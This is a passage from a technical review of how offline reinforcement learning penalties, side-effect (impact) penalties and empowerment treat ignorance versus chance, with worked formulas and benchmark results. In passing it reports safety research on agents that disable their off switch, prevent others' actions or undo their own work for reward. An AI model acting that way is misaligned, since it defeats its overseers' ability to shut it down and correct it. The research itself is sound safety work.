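The choice of penalty also mattered less than its settings. With the ensemble standard deviation, longer imagined runs and an automatically adjusted λ, Lu and colleagues raised the average score on the walking tasks by 43% over MOPO. When they used a search procedure to choose the penalty and its settings for each of twelve datasets, the average rose from 34.2 to 65.2. The search selected a version of the ensemble penalty for nine datasets and MOPO's penalty for three. On one of those three, a mixture of expert and mediocre data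 for the hopper, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. On the hopper data, at least, better settings removed most of that failure without changing what the penalty measures.

Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties detect large prediction errors better than they detect distance from the data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 at identifying the worst tenth of prediction errors and 0.79 at identifying the tenth of points farthest from the dataset. This may be an advantage, since a model can be accurate in some situations absent from its data, and an agent that avoided every unfamiliar situation would learn less.

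Later descriptions of MOPO's penalty conflict. Lu and colleagues named it "Max Aleatoric", and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a nearly identical name. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, MOPO-style methods typically penalize epistemic uncertainty, estimated by ensemble disagreement, and exclude irreducible randomness. This description fits MOReL's penalty but not MOPO's. A practitioner who relied on it could apply MOPO to a noisy task and expect the penalty to disappear with more data.

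### Penalizing rare actions without estimating uncertainty

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Kumar and colleagues, doesn't estimate uncertainty, so the question of which kind to penalize doesn't arise. They argue that earlier uncertainty-based methods performed poorly offline, where the estimates need to be very accurate. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues later used CQL's approach with a learned model for a similar reason: uncertainty estimates from deep networks can be unreliable.

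CQL adds a term to the training of the Q-function that pushes down the values of actions the new policy favors and pushes up the values of actions in the dataset. In the simplest version, each update lowers the value of an action by

w × (new policy's probability of the action / data policy's probability of the action − 1)

where w sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose the data policy chose a familiar action 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. If the new policy always chooses the rare action, CQL subtracts 9w from its value at each update. If the new policy always chooses the familiar action, CQL subtracts only 0.11w. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough w, the resulting estimate of the policy's value is at most its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, and individual actions may still look better than they are.

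This penalty depends on the relative frequency of an action, not on noise, so a well-known gamble that the data policy took often loses almost nothing. The penalty doesn't measure ignorance directly either, because it ignores the number of trials. In the example, the rare action loses 9w whether the dataset contains ten trials of it or a million. A designer with more data can choose a smaller w, however, because the penalty strength required in the proof falls as the data accumulate.

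CQL did best on datasets that mix several policies. On mediocre and expert data from a two-legged walker, it scored 98.7, while the best competing method scored 11.3. Excess pessimism remains a concern in this line of work. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) reduce it by learning from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that collected the data.

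CQL maximizes the average return, so it does not penalize risk from chance. A designer who also wants to limit that risk has to add something else.

### The case for one penalty on everything

In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) make the strongest case for merging the two kinds of uncertainty. They argue that a risk-averse agent should avoid a bad outcome whether it would come from missing knowledge or from chance. A treatment that harms a patient does the same harm whether or not the doctor knew the odds. Earlier risk-averse offline methods used one technique to stay near the data and another to avoid bad outcomes due to chance. Rigter and colleagues show that aversion to total risk can do both, which makes the algorithm simpler.

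1R2R trains seven networks like MOPO's and keeps the five that predict best on held-out data. It starts each imagined run from a state in the dataset and lets the current policy choose an action. It then draws ten possible next states from the ensemble as a whole. These differ because the networks make different predictions and because each network models noise in the outcome. 1R2R ranks the ten by their estimated value and continues the run from one of the worst. If the risk level α is 0.5, for example, it picks at random from the worst five. The policy therefore trains on consistently unfavorable outcomes. This penalizes actions with widely varying results much more than actions with predictable results, for which the ten candidates are nearly the same.

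In a one-step example from Rigter and colleagues, the agent's action is a number. An agent that maximizes the average prediction chooses 1, which lies outside the data, where the model's predictions are too high. Among the actions in the data, 0.4 has the highest average result, but its results vary widely. An agent that maximizes the average of the worst tenth of predictions (CVaR) avoids both problems by choosing −0.35, which is in the data and has more predictable results.

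### How noise can hide ignorance

Rigter and colleagues derive the size of the penalty for a simplified case in which the state is a single number. Each network predicts a bell curve with the same noise σ_A, the networks' means are spread around their center with standard deviation σ_E, and the value of the next state changes at a constant rate K. The CVaR of the next state's value is then

CVaR = average value − c × |K| × √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

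where c depends only on the risk level and is about 1.755 at α = 0.1. The penalty increases with either kind of uncertainty, as they intended. But the square root means that the cost of ignorance depends on how much noise is already present.

For example, if K is 1 and there is no noise, an action with an ignorance of 2 has a penalty of 1.755 × 2, or about 3.5. If there is also noise of 10, the total spread is √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2, compared with 10 for a familiar action. The ignorance now adds about 0.35 to the penalty, a tenth of what it added without noise, and this ratio is the same at every risk level. In the noisy region, the agent will therefore prefer the unfamiliar action to a familiar one if the model predicts an advantage of 0.4.

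For a single step, this assesses risk correctly, because a spread of 10.2 is hardly worse than a spread of 10. But in offline learning, the penalty also has to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the model. An error of 2 can easily create a false advantage of 0.4, and policy optimization favors actions that appear to have such advantages. A merged penalty can therefore be too weak a guard against ignorance where noise makes errors harder to detect.

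Repetition makes the difference larger. Suppose the policy takes the unfamiliar action 100 times, with fresh noise each time but the same model error throughout. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 100, the error contributes 200, and together they come to about 224. Applying CVaR to the total at α = 0.1 gives a penalty of 176 for the noise alone and 392 with the ignorance included, so the ignorance adds about 217. 1R2R instead applies its risk measure at every step and draws afresh from the whole ensemble each time, so it treats a persistent error as a new random error each time. Compared with applying CVaR to the total, its penalty for the noise is ten times as large, at 1,755, but its extra penalty for the ignorance is only about a sixth as large, at 35.

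To fix this, the designer would need to weight ignorance separately from noise, because increasing the overall penalty would raise the penalties for both in the same proportion.

### What the experiments show about merging

Rigter and colleagues compared 1R2R with two reduced versions. One uses a single network, so it is averse only to predicted noise and not to disagreement between networks. The other keeps the ensemble but removes the risk aversion. On the D4RL robot tasks, the full method was competitive with the strongest alternatives. Without risk aversion, training diverged on several datasets, including two of the three collected by a random policy, and the single-network version diverged on those two as well. On a more varied hopper dataset, the full method scored 92.9, the single-network version 85.0 and the version without risk aversion 55.3. Because these tasks are deterministic,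 the results support penalizing ignorance but don't test the effect of merging it with noise.

Two other tasks do involve chance. In one, the agent must convert 100 units of a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. Waiting for a better rate earns more on average but sometimes leaves the agent with a worse one. In the other, the agent chooses doses of two HIV drugs every 20 days over 1,000 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies randomly. The table gives each method's average over its worst tenth of runs and over all runs. Besides MOPO, it includes CODAC and RAMBO from the comparison. CODAC is averse to chance and uses pessimistic values to stay near the data, while RAMBO trains on pessimistic model predictions but is not averse to chance.

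| Method | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, all runs | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the currency task, nearly all the protection comes from aversion to chance. Removing the ensemble lowers the score in the worst tenth by 2.7 points, which is about the variation between training runs, while removing risk aversion lowers it by 32.6. Risk aversion also lowers the average score by 20.9 points. The ensemble probably matters little here because the state is only three numbers, which the data collected by a random policy cover well.

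In the HIV experiments, by contrast, guarding against model error seems to be enough, since RAMBO matches 1R2R on both measures without guarding against chance. The results of both reduced versions of 1R2R also varied widely between training runs, and Rigter and colleagues attribute the poor results of the version without risk aversion to unstable training in some runs. MOPO scored no better than a random policy. A penalty on the drugs' natural variability could explain that, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

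One method did well on both tasks, which supports the argument that a merged penalty is convenient when the designer does not know whether ignorance or randomness is the main danger. But in each task, a method aimed mainly at one of the two did about as well. Neither task clearly tests the case in the worked calculation, where ignorance and heavy noise occur in the same place.

Rigter and colleagues came closer to that situation by pushing the walking robots with random forces. On the eight datasets from mediocre or still-learning policies, the full method had the best score over the worst tenth of runs three times and came within 10% of the best score four times. One of the three wins was on the varied hopper data with strong forces, where it scored 51.4, against 30.5 without risk aversion. It did much worse on the mediocre walker data with strong forces, scoring 19.4 against 48.2 for the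 best competitor. They did not report the single-network version on these tasks, so it is unknown how much the ensemble contributes under heavy noise.

On datasets that mix expert and mediocre behavior, 1R2R often performed poorly. With strong forces applied to the walker, it scored 10.8, compared with 55.5 for CQL and 60.2 for a simpler method that partly imitates the data. Rigter and colleagues note that model-based methods generally do poorly on such mixtures. They add that their own networks predict a single bell curve, which cannot represent two distinct outcomes, such as staying upright or falling.

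The real records that make up half of each training batch helped keep the policy near the data, as did risk aversion. When Rigter and colleagues trained on imagined data alone, the score on the varied walker data with strong forces fell from 46.0 to 1.8. Enlarging the ensemble to twenty networks did not help, and on one dataset it reduced the score from 19.4 to 4.1.

The results also depend on tuning that an offline user could not do. Rigter and colleagues chose the length of the imagined runs and the risk level by testing the trained policies in the real environment, and tuned the competing methods the same way. The risk level was 0.5 for currency and 0.7 for HIV, much milder than the worst tenth used for scoring, because caution applied at every step accumulates. They suggest that future work use composite risk measures, which let the designer set the aversion to each source of uncertainty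 separately, and say this might matter when the two estimates are poorly calibrated.

### Dropping the penalty and adapting instead

Every method described so far fixes its treatment of unfamiliar actions during training. NEUBAY, introduced by Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, leaves this open until the agent is in use. It maximizes the average return over all the models that are plausible given the data, with no penalty for ignorance or chance. Like the Bayes-adaptive planner for the automated taxi, its policy uses everything it has observed during the current run.

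They illustrate the idea with two slot machines and 100 plays. The dataset covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The networks disagree roughly ten times as much about the second, so an agent with a strong enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first. An agent without the penalty tries the second machine briefly and then commits to whichever seems better. It earns slightly less than the penalized agent if the second machine is worse, and much more if the second machine is better.

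To learn this behavior, the agent has to practice in worlds where its ignorance persists. NEUBAY therefore picks one network at the start of an imagined run and keeps it until the end, whereas 1R2R mixes the networks again at each step. In NEUBAY, an error in the chosen network repeats throughout the run, so the agent can learn to recognize it from early observations. The agent can't do this under per-step mixing, because the next step may come from a different network.

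Removing the penalty brings back the overestimated values that pessimism was meant to prevent. Ni and colleagues counter this with long imagined runs. They estimate an action's value by adding the predicted rewards along the run to the Q-function's estimate at its end, discounted for the delay. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, the Q-function's estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps and 8% after 256. The overestimation comes mainly from the Q-function, so longer runs reduce it.

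The model is more likely to go wrong in a longer run, so NEUBAY stops a run when the networks' mean predictions disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It still needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but uses it to decide when to stop relying on the model rather than how much to penalize an action. On the D4RL walking tasks, the average score fell from 80.1 with this cutoff to 22.5 with a stricter one, set at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset.

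Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY had the best average result to date on seven, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The best pessimistic method averaged higher on each group of tasks, with 83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1 on the D4RL walking tasks and, among model-based methods, 64.9 against 28.8 on a set of mazes. NEUBAY compared best with other methods when the data were poor or moderately varied. It was among the best methods on five of eleven low-quality datasets and five of seven with mediocre behavior but reasonable coverage, but on only three of fifteen where mediocre data covered a narrow range of situations.

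Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and kept everything else the same. On the D4RL walking tasks, small penalties barely changed the average score, and the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. On mediocre hopper data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so pessimism still helped where the ensemble probably covered too narrow a range of plausible models. Each dataset that benefited needed a different penalty strength.

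Ni and colleagues, like Rigter and colleagues, tuned their method in the true environment, and many of their tests use the same deterministic robots. In a random environment, the agent would need more observations to distinguish a wrong model from bad luck, so it would adapt more slowly. Resolving ignorance after deployment also requires that a failed first attempt be tolerable. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues recommend putting the uncertainty penalty back.

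## Impact penalties that treat unexplored states as irreversible

Another way to make an agent cautious is to penalize it for changing the world more than its task requires. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but no designer can list every object the robot should leave alone. An impact penalty therefore applies to disturbances in general. Uncertainty is not part of its definition, but the agent still has to estimate what it has disturbed. In some of the first experiments, the agent's initial estimate for an unexplored state was the same as for a state with no way out.

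Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

Total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is a state for comparison, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β scales the penalty for that deviation. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit to a robot of saving a few steps by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

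### Measuring what the agent has changed

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what the agent can still reach. The reachability R(x; y) is, in its simplest form, the probability of ever getting from state x to state y under the best policy. A discounted version also falls with the number of steps the trip takes. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline state s′:

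d(s; s′) = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all states y

For example, a room with two vases has four possible states, since each vase is either intact or broken. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking both leaves only one reachable, for a penalty of 3/4.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, considers goals instead of states. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the reward for action a in state s as

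Task reward − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

Each Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could collect if it took the action and then pursued auxiliary goal i as well as possible. The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner reasons that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals probably also stays able to pursue the goal its designers intended. AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down gains ability.

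The choice of baseline also affects the agent's incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes that others cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues' agent took a dish off the conveyor belt, which kept a customer from eating it. The inaction baseline, a world in which the agent never acted, removes that incentive but can lead the agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and avoids both problems. To catch delayed damage, the agent must also simulate what would happen if it did nothing afterwards.

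### An unexplored state looks like a trap

These definitions assume that the agent knows which states it can reach, but in the experiments it had to learn this. Krakovna and colleagues' agent starts with a table in which R(x; y) is 1 if x and y are the same state and 0 otherwise, so it initially treats every state as a dead end. After each move, the agent records y as reachable from x if x leads to the start of the move and the end of the move leads to y.

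Krakovna and colleagues did not examine how this procedure scores an unfamiliar state, but one can infer it. Suppose the agent knows 20 states and can get from any of them to any other. It steps into a new state, for which it has recorded no exits. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison state is one of the familiar 20. From there the agent can reach all 21 states, while from the new state it can apparently reach only the new state itself. With undiscounted reachability, the penalty is therefore

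d = 20/21 ≈ 0.95

If the agent then finds a single move back to any familiar state, all 20 become reachable again and the penalty falls to 0. A real trap would also have a penalty of 20/21, but no amount of searching would reduce it. Until the agent has looked for an exit, it receives the same penalty whether it doesn't know a way back or none exists.

The false penalty can affect the agent's behavior even after the ignorance that caused it is gone. In a gridworld, a simulated world of squares, the agent often finds a way back one step later by leaving the new square, which corrects the reachability table. But the agent learns by Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state and revises it only when the agent takes that action again. With β at 30, the first visit to the new state incurs a penalty of about 29 points, which goes into the stored value of the move. If the agent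 has stopped exploring, it may never repeat the move and find out that the penalty is now zero.

A designer could avoid this by having the agent estimate how likely a new state is to have an exit. If experience suggests that one new state in ten is a trap, the expected penalty is a tenth of 20/21, or about 0.1. The agent then loses about 3 points for the move instead of 29, so it would make the move for a shortcut that saves 10. The designer could still add extra caution about ignorance, as in the credal driver, but as a separate setting.

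Still, assuming the worst is reasonable if traps are common and nobody can rescue the agent. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, studied agents that learn continuously, without anyone to reset them after a mistake. In one task, a simulated robot arm moves objects around a table. Moving the target closer to the edge raised the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach on the floor from 10% to 95%. That share stayed at zero for agents that started afresh after each episode, and also when a shelf caught falling objects within the arm's reach. Even small risks add up without resets, since an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent mistake at each step has less than a 1% chance of avoiding one for 5,000 steps.

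### A lucky escape looks like a permanent exit

In a random environment, the same update makes the opposite error, treating an unlikely return as certain once it has happened. Krakovna and colleagues note that the update assumes a deterministic environment, so the following example is an inference. Suppose the only way back from the new state is a jump that succeeds one time in a hundred, and a failed jump leaves the agent stuck until the episode ends. The true reachability of each familiar state is 0.01, so the penalty should be 0.99 × 20/21, or about 0.94. After one successful jump, the agent records a reachability of 1 and the penalty falls to 0. Later failures do not raise it again, because the update only adds routes.

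The error is smaller if a failed attempt only takes time. Suppose an exit works one time in twenty and can be tried any number of times. With a discount of 0.99 per step, true reachability is 0.83, while the table would contain 0.99.

More exploration corrects the first error but makes the second more likely. If the agent attempts the one-in-a-hundred jump in 300 episodes, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once and recording the exit as permanently open.

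### Why the experiments did not expose these errors

Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent plenty of time to explore. It began by acting entirely at random, steadily became less random over 9,000 episodes, and then stopped exploring for a final 1,000. They measured performance over the last 100. The gridworlds were small, so by then the agent had probably found nearly every exit that mattered, and any false penalties from its early visits no longer affected the results. The main test worlds were also deterministic, like the robot benchmarks in offline learning, so no exit depended on chance. The agent had a perfect model of the effects of doing nothing. The researchers also chose β for each penalty and environment using the agent's true performance, which a designer usually cannot measure.

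Under these conditions, the results mainly reflect the choice of baseline and deviation measure. In one task, the agent had to push a box out of its way and could either wedge it in a corner or take a slightly longer path that left the box movable. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led to near-optimal behavior with all three baselines. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed with all three because pushing the box in either direction made an exact return impossible and so incurred the same penalty. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility also avoided the sushi and vase problems.

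No published experiment appears to have measured how far the penalty is from the correct one by varying how much such an agent explores or by adding exits that open by chance.

### Attainable utility with learned values

Similar errors can arise in AUP, which doesn't need a table of exits but requires the agent to learn a value for each auxiliary goal. If these values start at zero, as they commonly do, an action the agent has never tried appears to make every goal unattainable. The sum of differences in Turner's formula then equals its divisor, so the full penalty is λ. Turner calculates the same penalty for an action that ends the episode, after which the agent really can't pursue any goal.

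Smaller estimation errors also count as impact. Suppose an action has no real effect on the agent's abilities, and each estimated value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the estimates for acting and for doing nothing averages zero, but its absolute value averages about 1.13σ. Using more auxiliary goals does not remove this bias, because absolute differences cannot cancel out. Estimates for unfamiliar actions are usually less accurate, so these actions tend to receive larger penalties even when they are harmless. More data would reduce this part of the penalty.

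Turner's gridworld agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its learned values for 2,000, so it had probably tried nearly all the actions by the end. It passed four of five tests with 30 random auxiliary goals, and five goals were enough on one of the tests. It failed the test that required leaving its off switch alone, because the effect of disabling the switch came too late for a one-step comparison to detect. A version that planned ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests.

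The experiments also used a learning rate of 1, so each new outcome completely replaced the previous estimate. This works well when an action always has the same result. But suppose an action makes an auxiliary goal worth 0 or 100, depending on a coin flip, while doing nothing makes it worth 50. The estimate for the action would jump between 0 and 100 and never settle at 50, so the apparent impact would always be 50, although on average the action changes nothing. A learning rate that shrinks over time would solve this.

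Turner's larger tests used SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, with billions of possible states. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network learned the values for this reward over a million steps, then stayed fixed while the agent trained with the penalty for 3.9 million steps. On levels with spawners, which create yellow cells at random, AUP collected 111% of the reward that the same learning algorithm collected without a penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. On three sets of levels without spawners, it caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects.

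These results show that AUP can work in a large world with some randomness, but not how much of the penalty came from unfamiliarity or chance. The side-effect score counted changes to green cells, while the spawners produced yellow ones. An untrained entry in a table keeps its starting value, but a neural network extrapolates from similar states, so its penalty for an unfamiliar state could be too high or too low. Because the value network is fixed, the agent cannot correct this error by visiting the state.

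Some of Turner's results suggest that poorly learned values matter. Richer auxiliary rewards were harder to learn and tended to go with more side effects. When the penalty weight λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving entirely, but an excessive penalty would have that effect even if every value were correct.

### When chance differences count as impact

Even an agent with perfect knowledge can mistake chance for impact if its baseline is random. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that doing nothing in a random world can lead to many different states, so the inaction baseline is a random variable. They also argue that a penalty should cover only impact the agent can predict. Lifting a finger may eventually change the weather, but the agent can't know how and should not base its decisions on that effect.

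Suppose a vase stands on a windowsill and a gust of wind has an even chance of breaking it. To compute the relative reachability penalty, the agent simulates a world in which it did nothing, with a separate random gust. There are two states, intact and broken. The agent can break an intact vase but can't repair a broken one, so the penalty is 1/2 if the vase is broken in reality and intact in the simulation, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average penalty and the penalty for an agent that averages reachability over the possible gusts before comparing.

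| What the agent does | Compare with one simulated gust | Average over gusts, then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 0 |
| Moves the vase to safety | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With a single simulated gust, the agent is penalized for doing nothing. In a quarter of cases, the real vase breaks and the simulated one survives. The reverse is equally common, but the formula counts only losses, so the two cases don't cancel. The agent can avoid the penalty by protecting the vase, which is the kind of interference the inaction baseline was meant to prevent. Protecting a vase may be welcome, but the agent would have the same incentive to interfere with anything that might change by chance, such as whether a customer eats the sushi.

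AUP largely avoids this problem when its values are accurate, because each Qᵢ is already an average over random outcomes. Naiff and Goel note that this is why AUP's baseline is not random.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a related method from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else. The agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete a random future task, but only to the extent that a reference agent that had done nothing could also complete it. If the task would take the agent N steps and the reference agent N′ steps, its value is the average of γ^max(N, N′), where γ is the discount per step. In a deterministic world, this reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that it gives the agent no reason to interfere.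 They discuss random worlds separately.

The formula can reward interference when the world is random. For example, suppose a future task lies behind a door that the wind leaves open or shut with equal probability, so the task takes 1 step or 10, with γ = 0.9. If the agent does nothing, it and the reference agent face independent winds. Both finish in one step only a quarter of the time, and the average value is 0.49. If the agent first wedges its own door open, only the reference agent can be delayed, and the average value rises to 0.62. Using the same wind for both agents would remove this incentive, but the designer would need a simulator that can replay chance events.

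The closest experimental evidence again comes from SafeLife. Turner tested a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On levels without spawners, the penalty generally kept side effects low but also reduced the reward. On levels with random spawners, the agent wandered erratically and usually collected no reward. Constant penalties for cells the agent had not changed could explain this, though Turner did not isolate the cause.

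### Learning whether actions are reversible

Later methods estimate reversibility directly from experience. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf et al., 2019) trains a network to give each state a number that tends to rise over time while an agent acts at random. In a small world with vases, the number jumped whenever the agent broke one and stayed nearly constant as it moved around, so penalizing increases would discourage breakage. Random noise in the observations blurred this signal, but the jumps remained visible. A clock in the observations caused a bigger problem, because the number then rose at every step, making even harmless moves look slightly irreversible.

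This method can also make the opposite assumption about missing routes. Rahaman and colleagues warn that it may assign the same number to two states with no path between them, and the penalty for changing from one to the other would then be zero.

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) comes closest to testing the assumption that unknown means irreversible. For each action in each state, its agent estimates the probability Φ of returning to that state within a few steps, and receives a penalty proportional to 1 − Φ. The starting value of Φ determines how the agent treats untried actions. In a gridworld with a cliff, the best starting values were 0 and 0.1, close to assuming that every move is irreversible. In a taxi simulation, where most moves are easy to reverse, the best values were 0.8 to 0.9. Starting near zero there led the agent to treat ordinary driving as irreversible.

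Each observation moves Φ only 1% of the way towards the latest result, so an action that starts at 0 needs 69 successful returns in a row to reach 0.5. In the reachability table, a single return is enough. Slow averaging reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky return for a reliable one, but it also prolongs the initial pessimism. Φ also depends on what the agent chooses to do, so if the agent could go back but has no reason to, Φ falls as though going back were impossible.

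The penalty was not responsible for the method's success. The tests of starting values used the full system, which also included a rollback that returned the agent to its previous state after a bad move. With the penalty alone, the agent did slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning in both environments. On the cliff, it scored −427.5 on average and fell 2.38 times per episode, compared with −399.8 and 2.21 for Q-learning. With rollback alone, it almost never fell. Rollback is easy in a simulator but assumes that someone can undo the agent's moves.

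A more direct approach is to search for a way back. Shaik and Venkataraman save the exact state of a simulator, try recovery routines suited to the task, and label the state irreversible only if they all fail. A failed search does not prove that there is no way back, but it is much better evidence than no search. They use these labels to check learned estimators and point out a weakness in those that judge reversibility from the order of events. An object out of reach on the floor and one sitting safely on the table both stay still, so the order of events does not distinguish them. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead trains an estimator on labeled runs. Identifying the first irreversible state in a run is enough to label the rest, since every earlier state is reversible and every later one is not.

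Recent papers extend AUP in other ways. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with inaction using values from imagined situations. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. Their method raises the weight of the penalty after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. However, it adjusts a single weight for all actions and does not distinguish an unfamiliar action from one with a known risk.

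## Empowerment and option value when the agent's model is incomplete

An impact penalty discourages an agent from closing off possibilities. Other objectives reward the possibilities available to the agent or to the people around it. The best-known measure of these is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. An agent that seeks empowerment avoids getting stuck and treats a state with zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

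Formally, empowerment is a channel capacity, the largest amount of information that a noisy line can carry:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all ways of mixing the actions

Here A is the agent's action, or a short sequence of actions, and S′ is the future state it will observe. The mutual information I(A; S′) measures how much an observer could learn about the action from the state that follows. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all ways of choosing actions, because it concerns what the agent could do. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks each action with equal probability, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between two distinct states.

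In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so eight reachable rooms give 3 bits. Relative reachability also depends on which states the agent can reach, but empowerment falls when the agent cannot reliably choose among them, and it does not distinguish whether the cause is ignorance or randomness.

### Two buttons and a lamp

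Suppose one button switches a lamp on and another switches it off. An agent that knows the wiring can choose either result, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If 11% of presses have the opposite effect, its empowerment falls to 1 − H(0.11), or about half a bit, where H is the binary entropy function.

Now suppose that presses always work, but the agent doesn't know which button is which and considers both wirings equally likely. In its averaged model, each button turns the lamp on with probability one half. The lamp's state then carries no information about which button the agent pressed, so the capacity is 0, although it would be 1 bit under either wiring. The agent could learn the wiring with one press, which would raise the capacity in its model to 1 bit. If the lamp instead lit up at random whatever the agent pressed, the capacity would also be 0, but pressing buttons would not raise it.

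| The agent's situation | Capacity of the averaged model | Average capacity over the possible models | Capacity once the agent has experimented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the wiring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knows the wiring, 11% of presses misfire | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does not know the wiring | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Knows that the lamp lights at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the wiring, but the lamp may be dead (even odds) | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

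Partial knowledge has the same effect. An agent that is 89% sure of the wiring computes its empowerment as half a bit, the same as for a lamp it knows to misfire 11% of the time. It chooses a room with an unreliable lamp over a room with a perfect lamp and unlabeled buttons, so it never presses the button that would have shown it which room was better.

### Why averaging cannot raise the value

The lamp illustrates a general result. Let M be the true model, which the agent does not know when it acts, so that its action carries no information about M. The information that S′ and M together carry about the action can be expanded in two ways:

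I(A; S′, M) = I(A; M) + I(A; S′ | M) = I(A; S′ | M)

I(A; S′, M) = I(A; S′) + I(A; M | S′) ≥ I(A; S′)

It follows that I(A; S′) ≤ I(A; S′ | M). The left side is the mutual information in the averaged model, and the right side is the average of the mutual information under each possible model. In other words, mutual information is convex in the channel. Under each model, the mutual information is at most that model's capacity. Since this holds for every way of mixing the actions, including the best one for the averaged model,

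capacity of the averaged model ≤ average capacity of the models

Salge and colleagues report the same inequality for an agent that does not know which state the world is in. They note that empowerment calculated after averaging over the possible states can be zero even when the average of the empowerment values for each state is not.

For a fixed mix of actions, the loss from averaging is the term I(A; M | S′), which can be rewritten as

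I(A; M | S′) = I(M; S′ | A) − I(M; S′)

The first term on the right is what the agent expects to learn about the model by acting and watching the result. The second is what a bystander would learn from seeing only the result. With unlabeled buttons, the agent learns 1 bit about the wiring from a press and the bystander learns nothing, so the loss is 1 bit. The loss is never more than what the agent would learn from a trial. An agent that maximizes the averaged value therefore gives up the most control in situations where it could have learned the most.

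Ignorance does not always lower empowerment. Suppose the agent knows which button turns the lamp on but not whether its light is red or blue. Seeing either color still reveals which button the agent pressed, so the capacity remains 1 bit. The inequality also compares the averaged model's empowerment with the average empowerment across the possible models, which may differ from the true value. In the last row of the table, an agent that gives even odds that the lamp is dead computes 0.32 bits, which overstates its control if the lamp is dead.

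### How ignorance enters the calculation as noise

For quantities that vary continuously, such as the position of a robot's arm, the confusion can be built into the formula. Salge and colleagues explain that without noise the capacity could be infinite, because an agent could encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a position. A standard approximation assumes normally distributed noise. For a single control signal with variance P and noise with variance N, the capacity is

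½ log₂(1 + P/N)

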